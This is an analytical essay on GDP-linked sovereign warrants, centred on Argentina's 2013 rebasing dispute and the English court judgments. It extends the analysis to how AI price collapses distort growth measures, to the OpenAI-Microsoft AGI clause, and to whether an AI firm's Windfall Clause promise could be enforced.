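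Trump's first choice to replace her was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a public critic of the bureau. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. A career official ran the bureau in the meantime, and it kept publishing unwelcome numbers, including an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent for November 2025, the highest in four years. In January 2026 Trump picked Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau. The autumn 2025 government shutdown did more visible damage to the data, because the bureau never collected enough to publish an unemployment rate or a normal consumer price report for October.

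Argentina went much further in 2007, when its government removed the technical staff and threatened independent forecasters, but it also began by firing people over an embarrassing number. American GDP figures come from a different agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which is part of the Commerce Department. Early in 2025 the department disbanded outside committees that advised on economic statistics, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to separate government spending from GDP. Such a change could alter a growth-linked payment without anyone falsifying a figure.

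Argentina's repair of its official statistics has proved fragile. INDEC planned to publish a consumer price index with updated methods on 10 February 2026. Eight days earlier, its director resigned and the economy minister postponed the index until Argentina achieved "disinflation", according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). The new method had been ready for more than a year. Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity economists say* (2026) reported that economists thought the existing index was too low.

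Switching to an international source wouldn't help much, because the IMF and the World Bank get most of their GDP data from national governments. Independent estimates like Cavallo's are cheaper and faster to produce than before, and they revealed the Argentine manipulation while it was happening, but they had no effect on the warrants because the contract used only INDEC's figures. A state's windfall promise could name a panel of outside economists in advance and let it replace the official growth rate with its own estimate whenever the two differed by more than, say, one percentage point for two years running. Coremberg's estimates differed from Argentina's official growth rate by an average of more than two points a year.

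## When the measure changes after signing

A thirty-year promise can go wrong even if every figure is honest, because statisticians change how they measure an economy. Bulgaria's growth-linked bonds had a weakness of this kind from the start, because their terms never specified which version of GDP counted. Prices there rose so fast in the mid-1990s that GDP in current prices could have passed almost any threshold while the economy shrank. But Bulgaria called the bonds early, and the clearest test of such wording came later, in Argentina's case.

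*Conversion of Bulgarian Brady Bonds* describes a different approach in Bulgaria's Refugee Loan of 1926, which gave both sides the right to revise the terms if the country's finances became much better or much worse. One debtor and a few lenders can manage that, but thousands of investors who trade a security every day can't renegotiate it, so they need a rule. Argentina's warrants had such a rule, and it led to a judgment for €1.33 billion.

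### What a new base year does

Statisticians calculate real GDP by multiplying each year's quantities by the prices of a fixed earlier year, the base year, so that inflation doesn't look like growth. Sometimes they switch to a newer base year, which is called rebasing. Argentina was using 1993 prices when it issued its warrants, and it also set the base case, the path that output had to beat, in 1993 pesos.

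Along with prices, a base year fixes which goods and services statisticians count, how they weight them and where the data come from. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, the Court of Appeal's judgment on the warrants, Popplewell (2024) gives computers and mobile phones as examples of products that a 1993 method would measure badly. The IMF and the United Nations recommend a new base year every five to ten years. Both sides therefore knew in 2005 that Argentina would probably rebase several times before the warrants expired in 2035.

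In 2014 INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, began measuring GDP in 2004 prices. The new series also covered more of the economy, which raised measured output by about 27 percent, apart from any effect of inflation. A revision of that size would lift a $100 billion economy past the $125.4 billion minimum GDP for payments on Ukraine's warrants, even if production had not changed.

Rebasing also changes measured growth, because the new prices give each industry a different weight. Argentina's economy grew 6.76 percent in 2008 at 1993 prices and 3.10 percent at 2004 prices. Some of that gap may come from INDEC's conduct after the government took it over, but that can't explain the gap for 1956, when output shrank by 0.18 percent at 1950 prices and grew by 2.78 percent at 1960 prices. The 1956 gap of 2.96 percentage points is almost as large as the 3 percent growth that the warrants required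 in most years.

### The payment for 2013

INDEC published output for the first three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices. While drawing up the 2014 budget in August and September 2013, the economy ministry set aside money for a warrant payment. On 27 March 2014 INDEC released the full-year figure, but only in 2004 prices. By September it had settled on growth of 2.93 percent. In December the ministry decided it owed nothing, because growth was below the 3.22 percent threshold for 2013.

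Four investors, led by the fund Palladian Partners, sued in London, since English law governed the euro warrants. Their case depended on a single clause. If INDEC's base year was "at any time" a year other than 1993, Argentina had to adjust the base case for each reference year as follows:

> Adjusted base case = base case × (real GDP in new prices ÷ real GDP in 1993 prices)

Both GDP figures in the fraction were to be "for such Reference Year", and the two sides disagreed about which year that meant.

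The holders took it to mean the year for which the payment was being calculated, so Argentina would calculate a new fraction every year. Argentina took it to mean the last year for which INDEC had published both figures, which was 2012. On that reading, Argentina would calculate the fraction once and apply it to every later year until the next rebasing.

The table shows the 2013 figures under each reading, in billions of pesos. Most come from the judgments, and the rest follow from them.

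| | 2012 | 2013 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, 1993 prices | 468.3 | 491.3 | 4.91% |
| Base case, 1993 prices | 361.1 | 372.8 | 3.22% |
| Real GDP, 2004 prices | 844 | 869 | 2.93% |
| Adjusted base case, holders' reading | 651 | 659 | 1.26% |
| Adjusted base case, Argentina's reading | 651 | 672 | 3.22% |

Output was far above the base case on either reading, so only the growth test was in doubt. Growth was 2.93 percent, which is above the holders' threshold of 1.26 percent but below Argentina's threshold of 3.22 percent.

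The holders' threshold fell so far because the new prices reduced measured output growth by about two points, and the holders' reading lowers the threshold to match. The fraction multiplies the base case by exactly the factor by which rebasing changes output, so the effect of rebasing cancels out. Under this reading, the warrants pay for a year if and only if they would have paid at 1993 prices.

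The 4.91 percent is an estimate by the holders' expert, Michael Davies, a former head of economic statistics at Australia's statistics bureau. INDEC never published that figure, and Argentina told the court that it had destroyed the data needed to finish the old series for 2013. Picken, the High Court judge, accepted the estimate, which combined the three quarters INDEC had published with its monthly activity index for the last quarter. In earlier years Davies's method had given almost the same results as the official figures.

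### Why the holders won

Both courts thought the wording was clear. Picken stressed the words "each" and "such", which point to a separate calculation for every year. Argentina's reading required adding a phrase about the last year with official data that is not in the clause. The clause also says "constant 1993 prices" without exception. At a second rebasing, say from 2004 to 2015 prices, Argentina would have needed those words to mean 2004 prices.

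Its economic arguments were better. On the holders' reading, Argentina would have to pay until 2035 according to a 1993 picture of its economy, which would become less accurate every year. No statistics office had kept an old series going after a rebasing. The growth threshold would change every year, and nobody could calculate it until the year was over. Argentina could even owe money in a recession. Its expert Eduardo Borensztein gave an example in which output fell 10 percent at 2004 prices but grew 3.3 percent at 1993 prices.

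The recession example is weak. Borensztein's example needed a gap of 13.3 points between the two series, and no two Argentine series since 1950 had differed by more than about 3.5 points in a year. The other arguments are stronger, and Popplewell wrote that Argentina's version might be preferable in several respects. But he thought sensible people could also have chosen the holders' version, so he would not override the words.

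He had some good evidence that sensible people would choose it. In a 2004 paper with Mauro, Borensztein himself had recommended that growth-linked bonds ignore data revisions after a certain point. The Council of Economic Advisers suggested the same year that governments could keep an old GDP series going until their contracts expired. The British government still links many of its inflation-indexed bonds to the Retail Prices Index, although it prefers a newer measure of inflation. In 2014 Guillermo Nielsen, who had led Argentina's restructuring as finance secretary, wrote on Twitter that the warrants should pay for 2013. He put the adjusted threshold at about 1.38 percent, close to the court's figure.

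The judges also worried that, under Argentina's reading, the government could affect its own payments by choosing when to rebase. Popplewell said that if Argentina had used the old prices through the end of 2013 and rebased in 2014, it would have owed the payment. Argentina answered that English law forbids such a choice if it is capricious or made for an improper purpose. It also had an innocent reason for the timing, because the IMF had set a March 2014 deadline for the new figures. Popplewell agreed that the legal rule would reduce this risk, but a government choosing between two reasonable dates could still pick the cheaper one.

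Finally, Argentina asked the judges to correct the clause as a drafting mistake. An English court can do this only if both the error and the way to fix it are obvious, and the judges found that neither was. Even if the drafters had wanted a single adjustment, they could have based it on 2004, 2012, 2013 or an average of several years, and each choice would have given a different base case.

Picken awarded about €1.33 billion in April 2023, or 7.02 cents for each euro of notional, of which €643 million was for the four investors' own holdings. The Court of Appeal upheld the award in June 2024. (Argentina had to put up €330 million before it could appeal, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds EUR 1.3 billion judgment* (2024), and had not paid the rest by March 2026.)

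The two readings imply payments of similar size but disagree on whether any payment was due. For 2013, output exceeded the base case by about 24 percent of GDP on the holders' reading and 23 percent on Argentina's. If growth had passed both thresholds, Argentina's reading would have saved it about €80 million. Because the growth test was all-or-nothing, the technical disagreement became a dispute over €1.33 billion.

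The judges seem right that the contract entitled the holders to a calculation under INDEC's old method, despite its faults, but the holders probably won a payment for growth that never happened. The IMF had complained that the old method overstated GDP, and in 2016 INDEC lowered its estimate of 2013 growth to 2.3 percent.

### Rebuilding the old series

The court also ordered Argentina to publish GDP in 1993 prices for every year from 2014 until the warrants expire, using a method as close as possible to the one INDEC used from 2006 to 2012. INDEC published figures for 2014 to 2022 in July 2024 and later added 2023 and 2024. By these figures, Argentina owes nothing for any year since 2013.

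In March 2026 the four investors went back to court. In Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), they accuse Argentina of breaching the order and ask the court to decide which years from 2014 to 2024 required a payment. They expect to show that at least 2017, 2021 and 2022 did.

Their best evidence is the figure for 2013. The court put output that year at 491.3 billion pesos, while the new series has 429.2 billion, almost 13 percent less. The new figure is also 8.35 percent below the 468.3 billion that INDEC originally published for 2012. Nobody, including Argentina, has suggested that the economy shrank by 8 percent in 2013. If the three quarters that INDEC published in 1993 prices were right, the new figure would mean that output in the last quarter fell by almost half from a year earlier.

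According to Palladian Partners, growth in the new series is nearly identical to growth at 2004 prices. That would be surprising, since experts on both sides agreed at trial that different base years generally give different growth paths. The investors infer that INDEC started from the 2004 series and altered it slightly. They can't confirm this because Argentina calls the main inputs internal working files and has refused to hand them over.

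The 2013 level of output matters because every later year builds on it. In Argentina's series, 2021 and 2022 pass the growth test but fall short of the base case. If the series instead starts from the court's 2013 figure and grows at Argentina's own rates, output is above the base case in 2017, 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it is about 494 billion pesos, just below the base case of 501 billion, which is consistent with the investors leaving that year out.

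The claim for 2017 is weaker than those for 2021 and 2022. Growth in 2017 narrowly missed the threshold in Argentina's series, so the investors rely on an activity index from a private consultancy whose chief economist was their witness at trial.

Argentina's lawyers argue that the old series overstated growth and that the new figures are the most accurate available. They may well be right about the economy. Coremberg's reconstruction of Argentine GDP put output in 2012 about a tenth below the official level, not far from the gap the investors complain about. But the order required figures close to what the old method would have shown, so even a more accurate series could breach it.

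Keeping an old series therefore protects investors less than the judges hoped. The debtor still produces the series, and by then nobody else uses the method or has a reason to check the figures. A contract could reduce the problem by requiring the debtor to give its data and calculations to an outside statistician at each rebasing.

### When one industry's prices collapse

Argentina's two GDP series differed by about two percentage points on growth in 2013, but in an economy with a lot of AI, growth estimates made in good faith could differ by forty percentage points.

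The reason is that AI gets cheaper so quickly. The research group Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls to a small fraction of its starting value within a year.

Suppose an economy produces 95 units of ordinary output and 5 units of AI services in the first year, all at a price of 1. In the second year, ordinary output stays the same, while AI services rise tenfold to 50 units and their price falls to 0.1. The table shows four ways to measure the economy's growth.

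| Prices used | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's prices | 95 + 5 = 100 | 95 + 50 = 145 | 45% |
| Second year's prices | 95 + 0.5 = 95.5 | 95 + 5 = 100 | 4.7% |
| Fisher average | | | 23% |
| Each year's own prices (money terms) | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The Fisher average is the square root of 1.45 × 1.047, which is 1.23. It averages two measures that err in opposite directions. Using old prices overstates the benefit, because people who bought 5 units at the old price wanted 50 only after the price fell. Using new prices understates it, because some of the extra units are worth nearly the old price to buyers.

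Even the compromise figure depends on which averaging convention is used. The Törnqvist index, another common average, weights each industry's growth by its share of spending and usually gives almost the same answer as the Fisher index. Here it gives 12 percent, about half the Fisher figure, because the price change is so large.

Countries already measure growth differently. Popplewell mentions that Britain and the United States both use chain linking, which updates prices continually instead of fixing a base year for a decade. But the American version uses the Fisher average, while the British one values each year's output at the previous year's prices. The same economy would therefore grow by about 23 percent in American statistics and 45 percent in British ones.

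The next table applies the Argentine and Ukrainian payment rules to this economy and shows payments as shares of GDP. As in the earlier example, output starts 10 percent above Argentina's base case, which rises 3 percent a year. The economy is large enough to meet Ukraine's minimum, and no cap applies.

| Measured growth | Argentina's rule | Ukraine's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| 23% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
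| 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

Ukraine's formula is much more sensitive because of its 40 percent band. If statisticians measured growth at the first year's prices, the government would owe more than a tenth of GDP. It would have no extra tax revenue to pay with, because total income in money terms is the same in both years.

The problem arises even if the AI industry starts at half a percent of output instead of 5 percent. Growth would then be 4.5 percent at old prices, 2.5 percent on the Fisher average and 0.5 percent at new prices. With a 3 percent threshold like Argentina's, only growth measured at old prices would trigger a payment.

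A fixed base year makes the distortion grow. If the same thing happened again in a third year, with ten times the quantity at a tenth of the price, total output at the first year's prices would be 595. That is 310 percent growth in one year, though the industry still earns only 5 in money. The clause in Argentina's warrants, as the courts read it, would tie payments to this kind of series for the life of the contract. The clause was reasonable for an economy whose prices change slowly, but it would be very dangerous for a government that expects AI to grow fast.

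This example assumes that statisticians can identify a unit of AI service, which is difficult. Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, but many customers keep moving to newer models that do more and cost more. A statistics office that compared the price of last year's best model with this year's might find hardly any fall. It would then need to decide how much better the new model is, and measured growth would depend heavily on that decision.

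### Measures that need no base year

A promise to share money is easier to keep if it is tied to an amount of money, such as GDP in current prices. That measure needs no base year, and it did not grow in the example because the country had no more income to share. Its drawback is that inflation can raise it when nobody is better off. Benford and colleagues explain that the designers of a model growth-linked bond in 2017 had Argentina's experience in mind and put simplicity first.

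The Windfall Clause mostly avoids the problem, because inflation affects a firm's profit and gross world product alike if both are in the same year's current dollars. But a contract would still have to say how to convert other countries' output into dollars. World output is well over 50 percent larger when adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries than when converted at market exchange rates. A firm with profits of $1.3 trillion would be above the 1 percent threshold at market rates and below it after that adjustment.

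Firms could also owe less on the same profit if statisticians decided to count free AI services as output, because measured world output would rise. The parties could limit this effect by naming a published series and requiring an adjustment when its coverage changes by more than, say, 2 percent.

A money measure can also miss the gains that people care about most. In the example, customers get ten times as much AI for the same total price and no firm earns more, so a promise that depends on profits would pay nothing. This seems acceptable, since the public would already benefit as customers, but it would not help someone who lost a job to the cheaper AI.

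### The AGI clause

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger that was much harder to measure than GDP, the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reaching it would end Microsoft's rights, whereas reaching the trigger in a GDP warrant starts payments.

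OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, as VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. The board could therefore end some of OpenAI's largest obligations by declaring AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and Fortune (2025) reported that it worried about a premature declaration.

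OpenAI and Microsoft first tried to make the definition of AGI more exact. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This replaced an argument about intelligence with an amount of money, but someone still had to forecast whether the systems could generate that much, and OpenAI would know more about its systems than Microsoft did.

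In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before. Transformer pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. An independent panel can stop one side from cheating, but independence would not help experts resolve a disagreement about what AGI means.

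Six months later the companies dropped the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) put the rate at 20 percent. The cap is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026). At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue subject to the share.

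Both companies now have terms that an accountant can check. To get them, they stopped tying Microsoft's payments to what they had originally cared about, which was whether OpenAI builds AGI.

A windfall promise that took effect when a firm reached AGI would have the same problem, but worse. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but Microsoft could resist because it had lawyers, a large shareholding and a cloud business that OpenAI needed. A firm that had to start paying the public once it reached AGI would gain from declaring it late, and nobody with comparable power would be there to object.

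## Why a promisor would pay, and who can make it pay

A firm or government can be relied on to pay what it promised only if breaking the promise would cost it at least as much as keeping it. If P is the payment and C is everything the promisor would lose by refusing, then:

> The promisor pays only if C ≥ P

For a windfall of size W, the largest share that outsiders can believe in is therefore C ÷ W. (Some promisors pay anyway, as Google did when it funded its foundation without a contract, but it would be rash to count on this with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.)

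### One penalty and two windfalls

Suppose an AI firm would lose $20 billion by breaking its promise, as customers and staff left and political trouble followed. The table applies that figure to two levels of annual profit in a world economy of $100 trillion.

| | Profit of $200 billion | Profit of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest credible payment | $20 billion (10% of profit) | $20 billion (1% of profit) |
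| Owed under the Windfall Clause's 2020 brackets | $1 billion | $209 billion |
| Would the firm pay? | Yes | No |

The share the firm can credibly promise falls as the windfall grows, while the clause requires a larger share. Profit rises tenfold between the two columns, and the payment rises 209-fold. The firm has even more reason to break the promise if doing so once also frees it from later payments, because $209 billion a year forever is worth about $2.1 trillion today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

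*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) has a model of borrowing with the same structure. If a borrower refuses to repay, a court seizes her fixed endowment and gives it to the lender, so she repays only if she owes no more than the endowment is worth. Only she knows how much it is worth. An AI firm would also know better than the public how much breaking its promise would hurt it.

A court that can order full payment changes the problem, because the amount it can take grows with the debt. Suppose the firm loses R in reputation if it refuses to pay, and a court would make it pay in full with probability q. Refusing saves money only when the court fails, so the firm pays if:

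> P ≤ R ÷ (1 − q)

If R is $20 billion, a court that succeeds half the time can make a promisor pay up to $40 billion, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time can make it pay up to $200 billion. To make the firm in the example pay $209 billion, the court would have to succeed slightly more than 90 percent of the time.

### What keeps governments paying

Economists have studied this problem mostly in government debt, where q is low. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, call weak enforcement the defining feature of such debt. In their basic model, a government can abandon its plans at any time, so a schedule of payments that vary with the economy is credible only if, in every state of the economy, the government would rather continue than walk away.

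Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, applied this idea to debts whose payments depend, by unwritten understanding, on how well the borrower is doing. Lenders forgive a government that pays less after a disaster, which the paper calls excusable default, but they stop lending to one that refuses to pay when it could. The government therefore compares what it would save by refusing with the value of future borrowing. If access to loans is worth $2 billion a year to it, a government with a 5 percent discount rate would pay up to $40 billion to keep that access, while one with a 20 percent rate would pay only up to $10 billion.

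In this model, the government is most tempted to refuse payment in the best years, when it owes the most. Lenders foresee this, so they lend less and expect smaller payments in good years than they would if the government could bind itself to pay. A windfall promise comes due only in the promisor's best years, so by the same logic the public should value it as if payments were capped at what the promisor would lose by breaking it, whatever the contract says.

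The historical record fits the theory only loosely. Most defaults begin in bad times, but Aguiar and Amador cite research on 169 defaults in which more than a third began when national income was at or above its trend. Some governments chose not to pay when they probably could have.

Economists also disagree about how much a reputation for repaying is worth. Bulow and Rogoff's *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* points out that the threat of losing access to credit works only if nobody will sell a defaulter other financial assets, such as shares, bonds or insurance. A government that can still buy these could save the money it owes and draw on it in bad years. Cole and Kehoe, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, answered that a default can also damage a government's other relationships, and that the threat of this wider damage can support large debts.

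For an AI firm, the wider damage from breaking a promise matters more than the loss of credit. A firm making $2 trillion a year hardly needs investors, but it may still need customers, researchers and permission to operate. If its own systems eventually do most of the research, it will also need researchers less, so breaking its promise could hurt it less just as the payment comes due.

### A promise among rivals

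Rivals in an AI race might have another reason to promise. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to an earlier model of such a race. Each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every firm gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much firms dislike losing to a rival.

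Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it accepted defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, which creates a 60 percent chance of disaster but gives the rival no reason to overtake, because the rival expects 0.2 either way.

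Now suppose both firms have promised to donate 65 percent of the prize to causes they like, and value each donated dollar at 80 cents. Each firm has less to lose if its rival wins, because it also values the rival's donations. The leader can raise its safety to 1 without being overtaken. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, and the rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.70.

The benefits are larger in more dangerous races. In the paper's standard case, with two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, both gain from pledging the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at more than about 58 cents. With five firms, the formula gives about 33 cents. To get firms to join, Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which no pledge takes effect until every competitor has signed, so no firm risks being the only one to give its profits away.

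Bova and colleagues also found that firms would usually prefer the clause to no clause even after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want a weaker one. They conclude that early pledges are credible, but this is true only during the race. Once a firm has won safely, it has already benefited from its rivals' restraint, and in the example it would get 1 by keeping everything and 0.87 by paying. If the prize is $2 trillion, the firm needs to face a penalty of about $260 billion to have a reason to pay. If its rivals expect it to break its word, losing is as bad for them as it would be without the promise, and safety falls back to 0.4.

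Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but their model does not include a court. It also favours the clause by assuming that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that every firm values the donations equally.

The last assumption is important. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a reply to the 2020 proposal, argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of the firms that signed it, which would concentrate power further. If the winner's managers chose where the donations went, rivals might dislike the donations as much as the winner's profits. In the model, the clause would then do nothing to slow the race.

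An assurance contract could also breach competition law, since rivals would be making their plans conditional on one another's. Bridge, in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, thought it unlikely but possible that British regulators would treat industry-wide adoption as an illegal arrangement between competitors. The agreement would then be void, and each firm could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Bridge advised signatories not to urge their competitors to join, but an assurance contract can't work unless someone urges them to.

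### What refusing to pay has cost Argentina

Argentina's dispute over its 2013 warrant payment gives some idea of the consequences for a government that breaches. The holders won in an English court. *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), issued by their law firm, Quinn Emanuel, describes the judgment as final but "substantially unpaid". In March 2026 Argentina still owed about €1.6 billion, more than eleven years after the payment fell due. The holders are now claiming another €1.58 billion, including interest, for later years.

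The English courts had the most leverage over Argentina when it wanted something from them. To appeal, Argentina put up €330 million, which the holders could claim if the appeal failed. It had no such reason to hand over the rest of what it owed.

The interest on the unpaid sum is 2 percentage points above EURIBOR, the rate at which European banks lend to one another. Investors would charge Argentina much more to lend it the money, so it saves by delaying. If the interest averaged 3 percent a year and Argentina's borrowing cost 10 percent, waiting eleven years would cut the real cost of the debt roughly in half, even if Argentina then paid in full. A windfall contract would need a much higher rate for late payment.

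Argentina's need for new loans has not made it pay either. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2025), the country accepted that it owed the money but would not discuss repayment until it had settled its new loan programme with the IMF. In April 2025 the IMF added the judgment to its count of Argentina's public debt and went ahead with the programme. The holders called the unpaid judgment an obstacle to Argentina's return to the capital markets, and they may be right, but a year later Argentina had still not paid them.

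Creditors can try to seize a government's property abroad, but the law protects most of it. American law generally lets them take only property that the government uses for business in the United States. In 2012, a fund that had refused to exchange its bonds after Argentina's 2001 default persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship. An international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it that December.

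A different method worked much better. A federal court in New York barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted the exchanges unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 rather than comply, and settled for billions of dollars in 2016, after a change of government. The order relied on a promise of equal treatment in the old bonds, and lawyers have since reworded that promise in many new ones. A contract can thus make breach more damaging to the debtor by preventing it from cheating one creditor while dealing normally with the others. A windfall promise could do the same by barring the firm from paying dividends or buying back shares while it owed money to the public.

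### Permission to sue in New York

The courts have not yet decided whether Argentina owes holders of the dollar warrants anything. The hedge fund Aurelius sued in 2019, claiming nearly $160 million on warrants with a notional of $1.4 billion, and other funds joined with similar claims. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the funds had not met the contract's conditions for suing, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Hedge funds revive dispute over Argentina GDP-linked securities*. One condition required at least 25 percent of holders to make a written request to the trustee, the institution that acts for all of them.

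Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that the funds filed a new complaint in January 2026, saying they had now met the conditions. They had spent almost seven years trying to establish their right to be heard.

Such conditions sensibly stop a single investor with a small grievance from drawing everyone into a lawsuit, and professional investors can find one another and organise more easily than the public can. If everyone in the world had an equal claim under a windfall promise, a 25 percent rule would require about two billion signatures.

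### Who could sue an AI firm

Few of the existing promises give an outsider the right to sue. Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, and the company owns its Public Benefit Fund. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. The OpenAI Foundation could presumably enforce its warrant, but it would be suing a company it controls.

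The Windfall Clause would give this right to the distributor, the organisation that receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the contract would bind the firm under American law even if the distributor gave nothing in return, because American courts often enforce promises to charities. English courts are less willing to enforce a one-sided promise, so the distributor should give something in return, such as publicity for the firm's commitment.

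Somebody must also watch the distributor, which might accept too small a settlement or misuse the money. In the United States this job usually falls to state attorneys general, who have little incentive to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Manne, in which a charity's charter gives a named outside party the right to inspect its conduct and sue its managers.

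#### Shareholders who object

A firm's shareholders might try to stop it from paying, but O'Keefe and colleagues think they would probably fail in Delaware. Shareholders normally have three years from the signing to claim that the directors breached their duties, and later payments do not restart that period. Courts are also reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent third party. In a case over the sale of the energy company El Paso, a Delaware judge found that shareholders would probably win on the merits, but still refused to rewrite the deal because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms.

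Shareholders could elect new directors to break the contract, which would be easier than suing, as Will Greenman pointed out in comments on Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*. This would make sense for them if a court awarded the distributor only what the promise was worth on the day the firm signed it. In the 2020 report's example, the firm would then pay about $649 million in damages instead of $488 billion a year.

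Bridge replied that English courts award damages for the losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract, and the parties to a Windfall Clause would obviously have had enormous profits in mind. Greenman agreed that this would work against a firm that had already earned a windfall and refused to pay, but he was more worried about a firm that acted before earning one.

#### Moving the business out of reach

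O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a signatory would gain nothing by selling its AI business to a firm that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit. This is right if the price reflects what the business will earn.

Greenman imagined a case in which shareholders get around a firm's promise to share windfalls. A well-informed shareholder thinks that one of the firm's units has a 30 percent chance of soon earning a windfall, and few other people know this. The shareholder gets the firm to sell the unit to a company that has not signed the promise, in exchange for that company's shares, which the firm gives to its own shareholders. If the unit sells for $200 billion, and all of that counts as profit, the firm owes $1 billion under the 2020 brackets. The new owner owes nothing, even if the unit later earns $2 trillion a year.

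The distributor could sue, but it would have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale. If the unit has a 30 percent chance of producing payments of $209 billion a year, starting next year and discounted at 10 percent, the distributor has lost a claim worth $627 billion. The damages depend on which probability the judge accepts.

| Chance of a windfall accepted by the court | Damages | Loss the distributor can't recover |
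|---|---|---|
| 30% | $627 billion | Nothing |
| 5% | $105 billion | $522 billion |
| 1% | $21 billion | $606 billion |
| Too speculative to count | Nothing | $627 billion |

A judge would hesitate to find that one unit of a company was likely to earn more than 1 percent of world output, especially if the company's own engineers testified that it wasn't. The company would also hold most of the evidence. Greenman suggested that the contract could set the damages in advance, but thought the distributor would probably prefer a court order requiring the company to keep its promise.

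A court might not grant that order if an innocent buyer already owned the unit. American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith, which would help against deliberate evasion, but English courts rarely imply one and have sometimes read even written versions narrowly. Bridge's post on English law therefore recommends specific prohibitions, such as barring the firm from transferring intellectual property in exchange for shares without giving the distributor a day's notice. The distributor could then ask a court to block the transfer.

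A stronger rule would forbid the firm from transferring its main models to anyone who had not signed the clause. The distributor would then only have to prove that a transfer had taken place, which a court could decide without forecasting the future of AI. The rule would make the models harder to sell, so firms would resist it.

### Trillions of dollars for lawyers

A firm facing a large enough bill could also spend enormous sums looking for loopholes. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this objection in a 2020 critique that O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike*. If a firm earned $11 trillion in a year, Leike wrote, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause, years earlier, might have $10 million, a millionth as much. The most lopsided case he discussed was McDonald's libel suit against two British activists,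 who lost on most points. They spent about £30,000 over ten years, while the company reportedly spent several million dollars, less than a thousand times as much.

Leike said that he invented his numbers, and the $10 trillion is too high for the clause as sketched. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2.3 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. That is still about 230,000 times the drafting budget. But each extra dollar of legal spending helps less, because a court can hear only so many arguments. Bribery and political pressure may not have the same limit, and O'Keefe and colleagues list them among the ways a firm could defeat the clause.

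The distributor would not have to pay for a lawsuit out of the drafting budget either. O'Keefe suggested naming one recipient or a few, so that someone has enough at stake to sue, and making the firm pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause. He also suggested borrowing standard terms from loan contracts, such as duties to share accounts and restrictions on moving the firm's legal home. He thought the best option was to turn the claim into a security that investors could trade.

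Argentina's experience supports this last idea. The investment funds Palladian and Aurelius could afford years of litigation because they held large numbers of warrants. The four investors in the London case were owed only about half of the award, and the rest was due to holders who had not sued.

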